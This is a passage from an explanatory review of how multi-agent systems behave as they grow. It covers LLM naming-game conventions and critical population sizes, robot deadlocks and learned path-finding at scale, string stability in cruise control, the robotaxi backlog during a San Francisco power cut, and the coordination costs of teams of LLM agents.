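The favoured word won more often in larger populations for every model and word pair. The critical size, above which every run that reached agreement ended with the same word, was 2 for Llama with "short" and "tall" but about 10,000 for QwQ-32B with "Black" and "White". An agent's first choice did not reliably predict how strongly a population would favour one word. QwQ-32B chose evenly between the words in all eleven pairs when its memory was empty, but its populations of intermediate size favoured one word strongly in some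 pairs and only slightly in others.

First choices were no better a guide to which word would win. The initial split between "her" and "his" was nearly the same for all four models, but Phi-4 and QwQ-32B populations moved towards "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations moved towards "his".

Llama also showed a reversal, with a single agent preferring "straight" to "gay" but populations of six or more favouring "gay". Repeating a five-agent test would not have revealed this, because more runs would only have made the tester more confident that larger populations would favour "straight".

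A convention could have turned out differently. People could just as well have agreed to drive on the other side of the road, for example. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) treats different outcomes in different runs as one of the marks of a norm, and notes that this variation disappears above the critical size. Whether a group of models has a norm in this sense can therefore depend on the group's size.

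### Luck against a slight preference

In a small population, a few early matches can by chance fill most agents' memories with the same word, and from then on everyone repeats it. In a large population, early chance matches reach too few agents to settle the outcome, so agreement takes longer and a slight preference for one word has time to build up.

*When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) compares these two influences in a simplified model. A speaker chooses a word at random according to its current leaning, and a listener shifts its leaning towards that word by a fraction α. A small bias, h, tilts speakers' choices towards one of the words.

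In each round, the bias moves the population's average by an amount proportional to αh. Chance adds random movement with a variance proportional to α²/N. The bias therefore starts to dominate when N exceeds roughly α/h, and starting from an even split, the favoured word wins with a probability of about

1 / (1 + e^(−Nh/α)).

If α = 0.5 and h = 0.01, an undecided speaker chooses the favoured word 50.25 per cent of the time, a preference that would take many thousands of trials to detect in a single agent. The favoured word wins in 51 per cent of populations of 3, 55 per cent of populations of 10, 88 per cent of populations of 100 and almost all populations of 1,000.

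The formula fits Flint and colleagues' results only roughly. Setting h/α to match the 72 per cent at N = 10 gives 57 per cent at N = 3 and 99.99 per cent at N = 100, whereas the simulations gave 59.9 and 98.1 per cent. The effect of chance shrank more slowly as N grew than the formula implies, perhaps because agents in that game use several past encounters and both partners update their memories.

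Tanaka also ran the game with GPT-4o itself, using the words "Dog" and "Cat" and no rewards. The winning word varied between runs with 8 agents but was always "Cat" with 800. So the effect doesn't require rewards for matching or agents simulated from extracted probabilities.

### An equation for very large populations

When N is very large, chance differences between agents average out, and an equation can replace the simulation. This approximation is the mean-field limit.

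Let x_k be the share of agents whose memory is in state k. Let P_k(i, j) be the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. P_k(i, j) follows from the measured choice probabilities. For example, if the first agent chooses "her" with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.6, both choose it with probability 0.42, in which case the first agent adds the match to its memory.

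Flint and colleagues derive the equation by counting how many agents enter and leave each state:

- Before an encounter, the first agent is in state i with probability x_i, and its partner is in state j with probability x_j.
- Adding up all the combinations, the first agent ends in state k with probability Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).
- It was already in state k with probability x_k, so the expected change in the number of agents in state k is the difference between the two.
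- The partner adds the same amount again, and a suitable unit of time absorbs the factor of 2.

The result is

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

The product x_i x_j assumes that an agent's memory is unrelated to its partner's. This is nearly true in a large population where anyone can meet anyone, because two agents who meet will rarely have met before.

A simpler case shows how the equation works. Suppose agents remember only their last encounter. After a match, they repeat the word. After a mismatch, they choose word A 55 per cent of the time. If a is the share of choices that are A, the equation reduces to

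da/dt = 0.1 · a(1 − a).

This is positive whenever both words are in use, so A always gains. Starting from an even split, A's share reaches 99 per cent after about 46 encounters per agent. But with two agents, A wins only 55 per cent of the time, because the first match decides the outcome.

### Stable agreement and basins of attraction

In the example above, agreement on B is unstable, because if a few agents switch to A, more and more of the others follow. Agreement on A is stable, because a few agents who switch to B soon go back.

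For each model and word pair, Flint and colleagues calculated whether small deviations from full agreement on a word grow or shrink. Agreement is stable if they shrink. In most cases, agreement was stable either on the favoured word only or on both words. In the preprint's calculations for GPT-4o, it was stable on both words in all eleven pairs.

If both agreements are stable, the outcome depends on where the population starts. The starting points that lead to a given agreement form its basin of attraction. Agents with empty memories always start from the same point, in one of the two basins. A large population therefore always reaches the same agreement, although the other would also last if the population ever reached it.

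In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) measured how hard it is to overturn each agreement. They started populations of 10,000 in full agreement on one word and added agents that always chose the other. For GPT-4o, those agents had to make up a median of 17 per cent of the population to overturn the favoured word and 10 per cent to overturn its rival.

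In a small population, luck can do the same job as these stubborn agents. As an illustration, suppose that first choices are evenly split on average, and that A loses if fewer than 45 per cent of the agents choose it at the start:

| Population size N | Typical deviation from 50% | Chance that A starts below 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 points | 38% |
| 100 | 5 points | 14% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 0.07% |
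| 10,000 | 0.5 points | practically zero |

The deviations shrink this way because, when N agents choose independently, the share choosing A has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is each agent's probability of choosing A. For an even split, this is 0.5/√N, so a group must be 100 times as large for the deviation to be a tenth as big. If the boundary were at 49 per cent instead of 45, even groups of 1,000 agents would often end up on the wrong side. This may be why some critical sizes are in the thousands. The table includes only the randomness in the first choices, and later encounters add more.

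The same rate appears in games where each agent looks for its own best strategy. Mguni, Jennings and Munoz de Cote (2018), in *Decentralised Learning in Systems with Many, Many Strategic Agents*, proved that strategies that are optimal in an infinite population are nearly optimal with N players. The most an agent could gain by switching strategies is proportional to 1/√N. The proof gives this rate but not how many agents are enough, which depends on the game.

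Some large populations never agree on a word. When Llama agents choose between "less" and "more", agreement on either word is unstable, so a large population keeps using both. A small population can still reach agreement by luck, but this quickly becomes very unlikely as the population grows. Passaro and colleagues found that, when any agent could meet any other, agreement took an average of about 950 rounds with 100 agents and 189,000 rounds with 200. In the same setup, none of their runs with 1,000 or more agents reached agreement within 100,000 rounds. Someone who tested only 100 agents would see them agree fairly easily and would miss the failure at 1,000.

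### When one agent's behaviour predicts the crowd

Large populations are easier to predict than small ones if all agents behave the same way, any two agents can meet, and the population size N is well above the critical size. A researcher can then find the winning word by measuring one agent's 1,365 probabilities and solving the equation, without simulating a population. Below the critical size, the equation does not show how often each word wins, and very small populations may favor the word that loses in large ones, as Llama populations of fewer than six did with "straight" and "gay".

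*Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) gives an even simpler rule for a game in which agents keep lists of words. A listener model answers yes or no to each word it hears, and after a yes, both agents keep only that word. If the listener accepts words already on its list with probability π and new words with probability φ, the population moves towards agreement when 3π − 2φ > 1. If listeners never accept new words, they must accept familiar ones more than a third of the time for the population to move towards agreement. However, De Nobili and colleagues measured both rates during the runs themselves, which had 50 to 150 agents, so the rule is better for explaining those runs than for predicting new ones.

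The forecast can fail if agents only ever meet a few others. Passaro and colleagues placed populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents on several kinds of network, using Flint and colleagues' measured probabilities. The same word won most runs on every network for 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement. One of the two exceptions was GPT-4o with "she" and "he":

| Population size N | "She" wins if anyone can meet anyone | "She" wins if each agent has four fixed partners |
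|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 29% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 5% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 0% |

Adding agents makes both outcomes more certain, but in opposite directions. No increase in N would correct a forecast that assumed free mixing.

Fixed partners also changed whether Llama populations agreed on "young" or "old". With free mixing, no population of 1,000 or more reached agreement, but when each agent had four fixed partners, every population did. When the researchers kept four partners per agent but reshuffled them before every encounter, the populations again failed to agree, so the number of partners alone cannot explain the difference. Agents that keep meeting the same few others develop related memories, which the product x_i x_j in the equation leaves out.

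Assuming free mixing gives a better estimate of the time to agreement when agents have more partners. When each agent had four partners, QwQ-32B populations took up to 12 times as long to agree as they did with free mixing. With 16 partners, they took at most 1.8 times as long, and with 256, at most 5 per cent longer.

The outcome also depends on whether some agents have far more partners than others. On the most unequal network, stubborn agents had to make up a median of 3 per cent of the population to overturn an agreement if they held the best-connected positions, and 16 per cent if they were placed at random. An equation that treats all agents as interchangeable cannot account for this difference.

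Describing a population of different models requires measurements of more than one agent. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports naming games between different models from seven families, in which the stronger model's preferred word took over. Its explanation is that larger models stick more firmly to the majority word in their memory. A mean-field equation could still describe a mixed population, but it would need separate shares and probabilities for each model, as well as each model's proportion of the population.

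### A grid of agents with four neighbours

*Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (De Nobili, 2026) studies how agents influence their neighbours without rewards or memory. Each agent on a square grid has a state, "yes" or "no". The program picks an agent, tells its model the states of the four neighbours and asks which state it would like to have. The grids ranged from 10 × 10 to 35 × 35, and the agents used small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4-mini and Mistral 7B).

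De Nobili separated the models' own preference from the neighbours' influence by fitting the formula

log-odds of the preferred answer = 2(h + Jk).

Here h measures the preference and J measures the neighbours' influence. The number k runs from −4, if all four neighbours hold the other answer, to 4, if all hold the preferred one. In all three models, h was much larger than J. Llama responded most to its neighbours. When its answers were least random, h was about 2.8 and J was about 0.35. With these values, the formula gives a Llama agent a 94 per cent chance of choosing its preferred answer even if all four neighbours hold the other one.

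These grids are therefore close to the biased coin, since most agents agree because they share a preference and need little influence from one another. In the naming game, agents with no initial preference could still end up with a predictable winner, so interaction must have mattered. The task probably explains much of the difference, because agents on the grid get no reward for matching their neighbours. De Nobili also found that changing the prompt could greatly change how much preference mattered relative to influence. The largest grid had only 1,225 agents.

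### How far the naming-game results carry

The four models Flint and colleagues tested date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models may have different preferences, and the differences among these four give little basis for predicting those preferences. The general pattern is better supported, because it held when Flint and colleagues changed the payoffs, the length of memory and the randomness of the models' choices. It also held when agents gave each other short reasons for their choices, though this test did not cover the full range of outcomes, including reversals.

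Critics of an earlier naming-game study by some of the same researchers argued that data leakage could explain such results, since the models' training data may describe the game. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the researchers answer that they chose a standard task to compare models with people and with theory. They also point out that groups favoured some words even when individual agents did not. Training data may well have shaped how the models play, but it cannot by itself explain the effect of size in the newer simulations, where the same 1,365 probabilities govern populations of 3 and 10,000.

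The task is a bigger limitation. Agents choose between two words with no right answer, and none of them has information that the others lack. Agents that write software or negotiate have far more options, and evidence can change their choices. Seeing the whole group's choices may also affect the outcome. Flint and colleagues cite work by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia in which agents that could see these choices stopped reaching agreement when the group exceeded a certain size.

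In these studies, "bias" means only a preference between two words that earn the same points. Flint and colleagues use "collective misalignment" to describe a group's choice that departs from its members' initial preferences, and they take no position on which word would be better. If a population always settles on "her", that does not show that the same model would treat women and men differently in other tasks.

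## Robots and vehicles: crowding, blocked paths and growing disturbances

Unlike agents in a naming game, robots and vehicles take up physical space. Each one added to a shared floor, aisle or road occupies space that others need, and it can pass on disturbances, such as sudden braking, to those behind it.

### Each robot is also an obstacle

Output per robot usually falls when more robots are added to a fixed space, as it did in Milner and colleagues' simulated warehouse. One reason is that the number of pairs that could conflict grows faster than the number of robots. Four robots form 6 pairs, 16 form 120 and 40 form 780.

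If each robot spends 5 per cent of its time in a one-lane aisle, half of it in each direction, and the robots move independently, the chance that the aisle contains robots heading towards each other at any given moment is 0.7 per cent with 4 robots, 11 per cent with 16 and 40 per cent with 40. Increasing the number of robots tenfold, from 4 to 40, makes this conflict more than 50 times as likely.

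Such a meeting can become a deadlock, in which each robot waits for another to move and none can. Two robots are enough to block an aisle. At a crossing, four robots can form a circle in which each needs the spot the next one occupies. This deadlock could never happen in a test with three robots. Deadlocks tend to grow, because later arrivals queue behind the blocked robots and cut off their way out.

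Adding robots can also put a learned policy in situations that never occurred in training. On a grid, a robot trained in a team of four has only three teammates, so it never has robots on all four sides, and training cannot have corrected what its policy does there. Similarly, the strategy in the public goods game had a rule that never applied, and so was never tested, among four players. In *MARL-GPT*, Nesterova, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) say that learned multi-agent policies typically have difficulty with unfamiliar numbers of agents.

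### Two tests of policies trained with four robots

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Müller (2025) trained policies with four simulated robots, then ran them with more. Each robot had to reach its own destination on a grid that resembled either a factory floor or a warehouse with blocks of shelves. Müller used two learning algorithms, PPO and IMPALA, and compared the results with those of two conventional route planners, MA-A* and CBS.

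| | Warehouse: success with 4 robots | Warehouse: complete failure | Factory: success with 4 robots | Factory: complete failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (learned) | 96% | above 17 robots | 97% | at 18 robots |
| IMPALA (learned) | 90% | at 16 | 93% | at 17 |
| CBS (planner) | 83% | above 13 | 77% | at 13 |
| MA-A* (planner) | 100% | above 8 | 34% | at 8 |

PPO trained with four robots and kept a high success rate with up to eight in both layouts. On the factory floor, its success fell steeply above ten robots and reached zero at 18. In the warehouse, MA-A* was the best method with four robots but the first to fail as the number grew. The planners had one minute to find a solution in the four-robot comparison, so a failure there may mean that the planner ran out of time rather than that the robots got stuck.

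Some decline is unavoidable if a run succeeds only when every robot arrives. A 97 per cent success rate with four robots corresponds to 99.2 per cent for each robot. If that rate stayed the same, 87 per cent of runs with 18 robots would still succeed. In fact none did, so each robot must have done far worse in the larger team.

Müller attributes the decline to the growing number of combinations of positions and moves. But density also rose, since 18 robots are 4.5 times as crowded as four on the same floor, and the test cannot separate the two effects. Müller also trained each policy only once, so a policy from another training run might fail at 15 robots or at 20.

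Crowding had milder effects in a study of exploring robots. Díez and Aznar (2026), in *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design*, trained controllers with four simulated robots in a corridor about 20 metres long and 2 metres wide. Each robot sees through a single camera and cannot communicate. The researchers then put 2, 4, 8 and 16 robots in a different corridor with a narrow passage, without retraining, and counted how many of its 33 sectors they visited. These are the averages over 100 runs for the better of the two camera-based controllers:

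| Robots | Sectors visited | Distance per robot | Time with robots colliding | Collision time divided by number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.2 | 46 m | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| 4 | 22.5 | 47 m | 0.78% | 0.13% |
| 8 | 25.1 | 47 m | 4.35% | 0.16% |
| 16 | 27.8 | 46 m | 15.95% | 0.13% |

Collision time rose more than a hundredfold, but the last column hardly changes. The controller apparently handled each encounter about as well as before, but there were many more encounters. The distance each robot travelled also stayed the same. Sectors per robot fell from 9.1 to 1.7, but the map had only 33 sectors, so 16 robots could not have averaged more than about two new sectors each. The decline might be smaller on a larger map.

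These results depend on the simulation letting robots continue after a collision. In a separate test with four robots in the original corridor, Díez and Aznar made robots stop for good where they collided. Average coverage by the controller that had done better fell from 20.4 to 11.5 of 22 sectors, while coverage by a more cautious controller fell only from 19.4 to 13.6. Stopping robots after collisions would probably matter even more with 16 robots, because they collide far more often.

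Díez and Aznar also saw robot jams clear by themselves. The robots all run the same program, but their cameras have slightly different views, so two that meet head-on react differently and one gets past. They could otherwise mirror each other's moves forever. The task probably helped too, because an exploring robot can turn round and go elsewhere, whereas Müller's robots each had to reach a particular place.

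### Policies that carried over

If output per agent falls in a larger team, the policy may be failing in unfamiliar conditions, or there may just be less for each agent to do. The way to tell is to compare it with a policy trained at the larger size. Takahagi, Motokawa and Sugawara (2026), in *Post-Training Policy Replication for Strategy-Following Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this for teams that collect objects on a grid. They took one agent's policy from a team of four and copied it to every member of teams of three, four and five. Dividing their totals by team size gives:

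| Team size | Objects per agent, copied policy | Objects per agent, policies trained at that size |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39.2 | 39.3 |
| 4 | 33.5 | 36.0 |
| 5 | 29.2 | 30.0 |

Output per agent fell by about a quarter between three and five agents in both columns. Most of the decline therefore came from more agents sharing the same field, and retraining did not prevent it. The gap between the copied policy and the retrained ones was largest at four agents, the team size the policy was copied from. That gap must come from giving every agent the same policy, since the original four had learned to specialise in different areas.

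The comparison slightly favors the copied policy, which was trained for 30,000 episodes, compared with 10,000 for the team of three. The five-agent team was trained for 50,000. For six and eight agents, Takahagi and colleagues only mapped where the agents collected objects, so there is no evidence on performance for teams of more than five.

Their policy could run in a team of any size because its input marks all nearby agents in one layer. This input covers an area of 7 by 7 cells around each agent, however many other agents there are. An earlier version gave each agent a separate layer, so adding a fifth agent changed the input's shape and the network could not accept it.

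Büchi, Flageat and colleagues (2026), in *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, specialised agents differently, using a central network that takes in all the agents' observations and gives each agent a behaviour. The network reassigns behaviours whenever something important happens, such as a door opening or an agent dropping out. The share of tasks completed stayed stable at team sizes not used in training, in simulated navigation, spreading out to targets, pushing a package and football. No role belongs permanently to a particular agent, so a new agent does not need its own role. However, the network needs every agent's observations, which could be difficult to collect from a large fleet.

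The largest jump in size comes from Choe (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields*. Agents on a grid travel to a destination, immediately receive another, and carry on. The measure of success is throughput, the number of destinations reached per time step. Choe's policy works as follows:

1. A neural network with about 40,000 parameters reads the whole map, including the agents' positions and destinations, and scores every possible move at every location.
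2. For each agent, the program combines these scores with the shortest routes to its destination, looking four moves ahead.
3. An allocation step makes a location less attractive if several agents want it.
4. Each agent picks its most probable move, and the simulator cancels moves that conflict.

Choe trained two policies on small maps with around a hundred agents, one for warehouse-like layouts and one for irregular layouts such as city streets. On six larger maps with 10,000 agents, the policies had higher throughput than every rival method on three maps and were within about 1 per cent of the best on the other three. The policy for irregular layouts, trained with at most 140 agents, also outperformed the rival methods shown for a map with 16,000 agents.

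Density helps explain how it could handle over a hundred times as many agents as in training. Agents occupied between 17 and 34 per cent of the free space on the irregular maps during training, and the 16,000 agents occupied 31 per cent on the large map. An agent in the middle of the large map therefore had roughly as many others nearby as it would have had in training.

The form of the input matters here too. Choe also tested RAILGUN, another team's path-finding policy, which likewise reads the whole map. With 8 agents on small maps, its throughput was 0.52, compared with 0.61 for Choe's policy. With 10,000 agents, its throughput was 0.01 or less on every map. RAILGUN's inputs include each agent's number and its distance to its destination in steps, so the network received far larger values than it had in training. Rescaling both inputs to their training range raised throughput to between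 1.2 and 5.6. Choe's policy reached between 33 and 54 on the same maps, so the scale of the inputs explained only part of RAILGUN's low throughput.

The successful policies all use inputs whose format stays the same when agents are added, and they apply the same learned parameters to every agent. Takahagi and colleagues' policy uses local observations, while Choe's network takes the whole map as input. Matching the density used in training also seems to help a lot. None of this guarantees that a policy will work on a different kind of map. With 10,000 agents on a map of Berlin, Choe's warehouse policy had a throughput of only 7.2, compared with 33.0 for the policy trained on irregular maps.

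### Where the path-finding policy still breaks down

On the map where 16,000 agents did well, 20,000 caused serious trouble. Choe traced this to competition for space. If two agents want the same location, they form a group. If one of them also competes with a third agent for another location, the third joins the group, and so on. Choe measured the largest such group in each setting:

| Setting | Share of free space occupied | Average size of the largest group |
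|---|---|---|
| Training, up to 140 agents | 17–34% | 4 agents |
| 16,000 agents | 31% | 33 agents |
| 20,000 agents | 38% | 3,641 agents |

A 25 per cent increase in agents made the largest group more than a hundred times as big. Many small, separate conflicts had joined into one that stretched across much of the map. The allocation step repeats a calculation a fixed number of times to decide which agent gets which location. Choe hypothesises that these repetitions were no longer enough to settle conflicts over such distances, so agents chose incompatible moves and the simulator cancelled them.

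More computation recovered part of the loss. With 20,000 agents, 16 times as many repetitions raised throughput from 32.6 to 42.0. Letting agents choose again after a cancelled move raised it to 54.1, but results ranged from 40.0 to 67.5 across training runs. Each step took about 300 milliseconds, up from 24 with the original number of repetitions.

In a small warehouse, the breakdown also changed which method was better. OnlineGGO, one of the rivals, continually adjusts the guidance it gives agents according to recent traffic:

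| Agents in the warehouse | Throughput, Choe's policy | Throughput, OnlineGGO |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | 9.50 | 7.97 |
| 800 | 4.49 | 7.37 |
| 900 | 2.07 | 6.64 |
| 1,000 | 1.12 | 5.59 |

The ranking of the two methods reverses between 700 and 800 agents. A test at 700 would have favoured Choe's method, whose performance collapses with slightly more agents. Extra computation improved its results at 800 agents and above, but not enough to overtake OnlineGGO.

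Congestion can take time to build up, even when the number of agents is fixed. On a map of Paris with 10,000 agents, average throughput was 33.2 in runs of 2,500 steps but 23.4 in similar runs of 10,000 steps. Traffic gathered in an area that Choe interprets as a large dead end, and some versions of the policy never cleared the jam. Versions that Choe retrained with smaller adjustments towards the end of training kept traffic moving for the full 10,000 steps. Large-scale tests therefore need to run long enough for jams to form.

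### How a line of cars amplifies a disturbance

Cars can disrupt one another without competing for the same space. When one slows down, each car behind it has to react in turn. A line of vehicles is string stable if a change in speed does not grow as it passes from one vehicle to the next.

Suppose each car's speed change is 5 per cent larger than that of the car in front. The effect compounds like interest:

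| Cars behind the leader | Change grows by 5% per car | Change shrinks by 5% per car |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 times | 0.95 times |
| 5 | 1.28 times | 0.77 times |
| 50 | 11.5 times | 0.08 times |
| 100 | 131 times | 0.006 times |

If the leader slows by 1 kilometre per hour, the fifth car behind it slows by 1.3, which its driver would barely notice. The hundredth would have to slow by 131, which is more than its speed on most roads. Long before the hundredth car, cars come to a stop and the line turns into stop-and-go traffic, even though every car follows the same rule as in the five-car test.

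A simple cruise control rule shows where the amplification comes from. Let a car set its acceleration to

k(gap − h·v) + c(v_front − v),

where v is its own speed, v_front is the speed of the car ahead, and h is the time gap it tries to keep, in seconds. The numbers k and c set how strongly it responds to errors in spacing and to differences in speed. If the speed of the car ahead swings regularly up and down with frequency ω, the follower's swings are larger by a factor G, where

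G² = (k² + c²ω²) / [(k − ω²)² + (c + kh)²ω²].

This factor stays at or below 1 for every frequency if kh² + 2ch is at least 2. With illustrative values of k = 0.1, c = 0.3 and a time gap h of 1.7 seconds, the sum is only 1.3, so the line is not string stable. Slow swings that take about 36 seconds per cycle grow the most, by 5 per cent at every car. With a time gap of 2.4 seconds, all swings shrink, but fewer cars fit on the road.

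With the shorter gap, a quick swing in speed that repeats every 10 seconds still shrinks by half at each car. In a test with only quick speed changes, this cruise control would appear to damp disturbances, even though slow changes would grow without limit in a long line of cars.

Real cruise control can behave in this mixed way. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, drove a 2015 luxury electric car with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. They modelled its behaviour at the shortest and longest following settings, and neither model was string stable. In simulations with these models, however, moderately long lines of cars still damped some disturbances. The car could have passed a short test, depending on which disturbance the testers chose.

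According to *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019), unstable systems, like human drivers, can cause phantom jams, which seem to come from nowhere. The paper also describes experiments in which cars that exchanged information by radio achieved string stability, even with human drivers among them, because a car could respond to more than the one directly ahead. Cars on the market did not yet have these radio links.

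### Rules that stop working in larger networks

In the examples so far, each car would settle down by itself if the leader drove steadily. A larger system can also lose this basic stability, so that a tiny disturbance keeps growing with no further cause. *Scale Fragilities in Localized Consensus Dynamics* (Tegling, Bamieh and Sandberg, 2022) studies agents that try to agree on something, such as a common speed, by comparing themselves with their neighbours, using a rule that stays fixed as the network grows. A scale fragility is a loss of stability that appears only once the network is large enough.

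Take N agents in a ring, each connected to two neighbours. Each agent adjusts its acceleration according to how its position, speed and acceleration differ from theirs, with weights of 0.1, 1 and 1. The rule directly sets how fast acceleration changes, so this is a third-order system. A disturbance can be broken down into waves that run round the ring, and each wave has a number λ that measures how much neighbours differ within it. A wave grows or shrinks according to the solutions s of

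s³ + λs² + λs + 0.1λ = 0.

By a standard test for such equations, the wave dies out only if λ × λ is greater than 0.1λ, which means that λ must be above 0.1. The longest wave has the smallest λ:

λ = 2 − 2cos(2π/N).

This value is 0.108 for 19 agents and 0.098 for 20, so the ring is stable with 19 agents and unstable with 20. In a long wave, neighbouring agents are in such similar states that each receives only a weak signal of the error, and its correction becomes too weak for how slowly the agents respond.

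Retuning the rule can make larger rings stable, but any fixed set of weights still fails at some size because the smallest λ shrinks towards zero as the ring grows. With the weight on position lowered from 0.1 to 0.01, for example, the ring is stable up to 62 agents and fails at 63.

This smallest λ is the network's algebraic connectivity, a measure of how well its parts are joined. Tegling and colleagues show that rules of third or higher order fail in every family of networks whose algebraic connectivity shrinks towards zero. If the agents follow a leader and connections run both ways, limiting how many neighbours each agent has is enough to cause the failure. Second-order rules, which set acceleration directly, lose stability only in certain networks with one-way connections. They can still amplify disturbances along a line of vehicles, even when the system as a whole is stable.

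Connecting the agents differently can prevent some of these failures. *Scalability and Fragility in Bounded-Degree Consensus Networks* (2019) notes that agreement works well on expander networks, in which each agent has few connections but no part of the network is poorly connected to the rest. Software agents could use such a network. Cars that rely on their own sensors can respond only to nearby traffic, so they would need radio links to form one.

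### Learned speed controllers on Interstate 24

A few specially controlled cars might absorb disturbances that ordinary cars would amplify. In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) trained speed controllers to do this. They replayed recorded drives from Interstate 24 in Tennessee in a one-lane simulation rather than building a detailed simulation of a motorway. The controller receives the speed and distance of the vehicle in front and information about traffic further ahead.

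In simulation, putting the controller in 4 per cent of vehicles cut fuel use by more than 15 per cent on drives with many stop-and-go waves. The simulation had only one lane, so it left out drivers who change lanes to fill the gap in front of a car using the controller. Lichtlé and colleagues therefore added lane changes, and separately removed the information about traffic ahead. The controllers were robust to both changes.

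For this kind of strategy, the share of controlled vehicles matters more than their number. A hundred controlled cars would make up 4 per cent of a stream of 2,500 cars but only 1 per cent of a stream of 10,000. At 4 per cent, there are 24 ordinary cars between one controlled car and the next. If each ordinary car amplified a disturbance by 5 per cent, it would grow to 3.2 times its original size, and the controlled car would have to cut it to less than a third to undo that growth. At 1 per cent, there would be 99 ordinary cars in between, and the disturbance would grow to 125 times its original size.

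In November 2022, the CIRCLES research consortium put 100 vehicles on Interstate 24 near Nashville. According to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), the vehicles drove in the morning rush hour on five days to test several controllers, some based on mathematical models and others on AI methods. The automation assisted human drivers rather than replacing them. The team trained more than 150 drivers, who followed two fixed routes around a monitored stretch of road to keep the share of controlled vehicles high enough.

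The measurements came from roadside cameras. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) describes 276 of them along 4.2 miles of the road, with software that reconstructs each vehicle's path from the footage. Researchers can therefore see how a wave changes as it moves through ordinary traffic, which a controlled car's own instruments cannot show. In the road test, learned controllers ran on 100 vehicles at once on a busy motorway. The 15 per cent fuel saving, however, came from the one-lane simulation, not the road test.

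### A robotaxi fleet waiting for confirmation

Vehicles that are far apart can still hold each other up if they depend on the same help. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo's robotaxis stopped in the streets and blocked traffic. According to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the power cut affected nearly a third of the city, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. Waymo says the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. So many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

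Waymo also linked the problem to the size of its fleet. It said it had set up the confirmation process during early deployment and was now refining it to match its current scale, Reuters reported in *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025). An update would tell cars about a power cut so they could proceed more decisively.

An invented example shows why such a rule can work for years before it fails. Suppose remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute. If ten cars ask at once, the last waits 15 seconds for an answer, but if 1,000 ask at once, the last waits 25 minutes. On an ordinary day, the large fleet might send only ten requests a minute, because its cars run into difficulties at different times. A power cut puts many of them in the same difficulty at once. Hiring staff in proportion to the fleet would keep the wait short only if the company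 planned for such a peak rather than for average demand.

Waymo's explanation is plausible, but it comes from the company responsible, and the published figures do not show how much of the delay was due to fleet size. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks. A car that cannot reach remote staff would stand still, as would a car waiting for them to answer.

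Stanford CIS published an analysis noting that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing a jam could mean moving particular cars first. That is hard for a system that treats every car as a separate case, even if it handles each one well.

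## Teams of AI agents: coordination costs and repeated errors

Each language-model agent on a team may have to read what the others write, though the agents don't physically block one another as robots do. A team design that helps with three agents may not help with thirty, because there is more to read and the added agents increasingly repeat work the team has already done or mistakes it has already made.

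### What each agent has to read

If N agents can all write to each other, they have N(N − 1)/2 channels, one for each pair. Four agents have 6 channels, and 32 have 496. If each agent sends one message to all the others, the team has to handle 12 deliveries with four agents and 992 with 32.

Language models read and write in tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of a word, and can take in only a limited number at once. Suppose each agent sends every teammate a 2,000-token report each round. After five rounds, an agent in a team of four has received 30,000 tokens, and one in a team of 32 has received 310,000. Some models cannot take in that much text, and those that can have less room left for the agent's own work.

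Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, measured token use in debates where every agent reads what all the others have produced. On a test of web research, a team of two used 5.6 million tokens per question and a team of 16 used 48.5 million, but accuracy stayed between 28 and 32 per cent. Token use grew slightly faster than the number of agents and far more slowly than the number of pairs of agents.

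A central coordinator reduces the number of channels among 32 agents from 496 to 31, but it then has to read 31 reports, and the whole team depends on it. Larger teams are also more likely to have an agent stall. If each agent has a 2 per cent chance of stalling, at least one stalls in 8 per cent of runs with four agents and 48 per cent of runs with 32. A stalled agent does little harm if the others can carry on, but it can stop a team in which each agent waits for a particular other agent.

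### How many independent agents a team is worth

Even if messages cost nothing, an agent that gives the same answer as its teammates adds little. Statisticians have a standard way to express this. The average of N estimates, each with variance v and each pair with correlation ρ, has a variance of

v · [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N.

A team's effective size is the number of independent estimates, M, that would be as informative as its N correlated estimates. If each estimate has variance v, the average of M independent estimates has variance v/M. Setting this equal to the variance of the average of N estimates with pairwise correlation ρ gives M = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

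Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, add the assumption that correlation changes with team size as ρ = cN^(−b). The formula becomes

effective size = N / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−b)).

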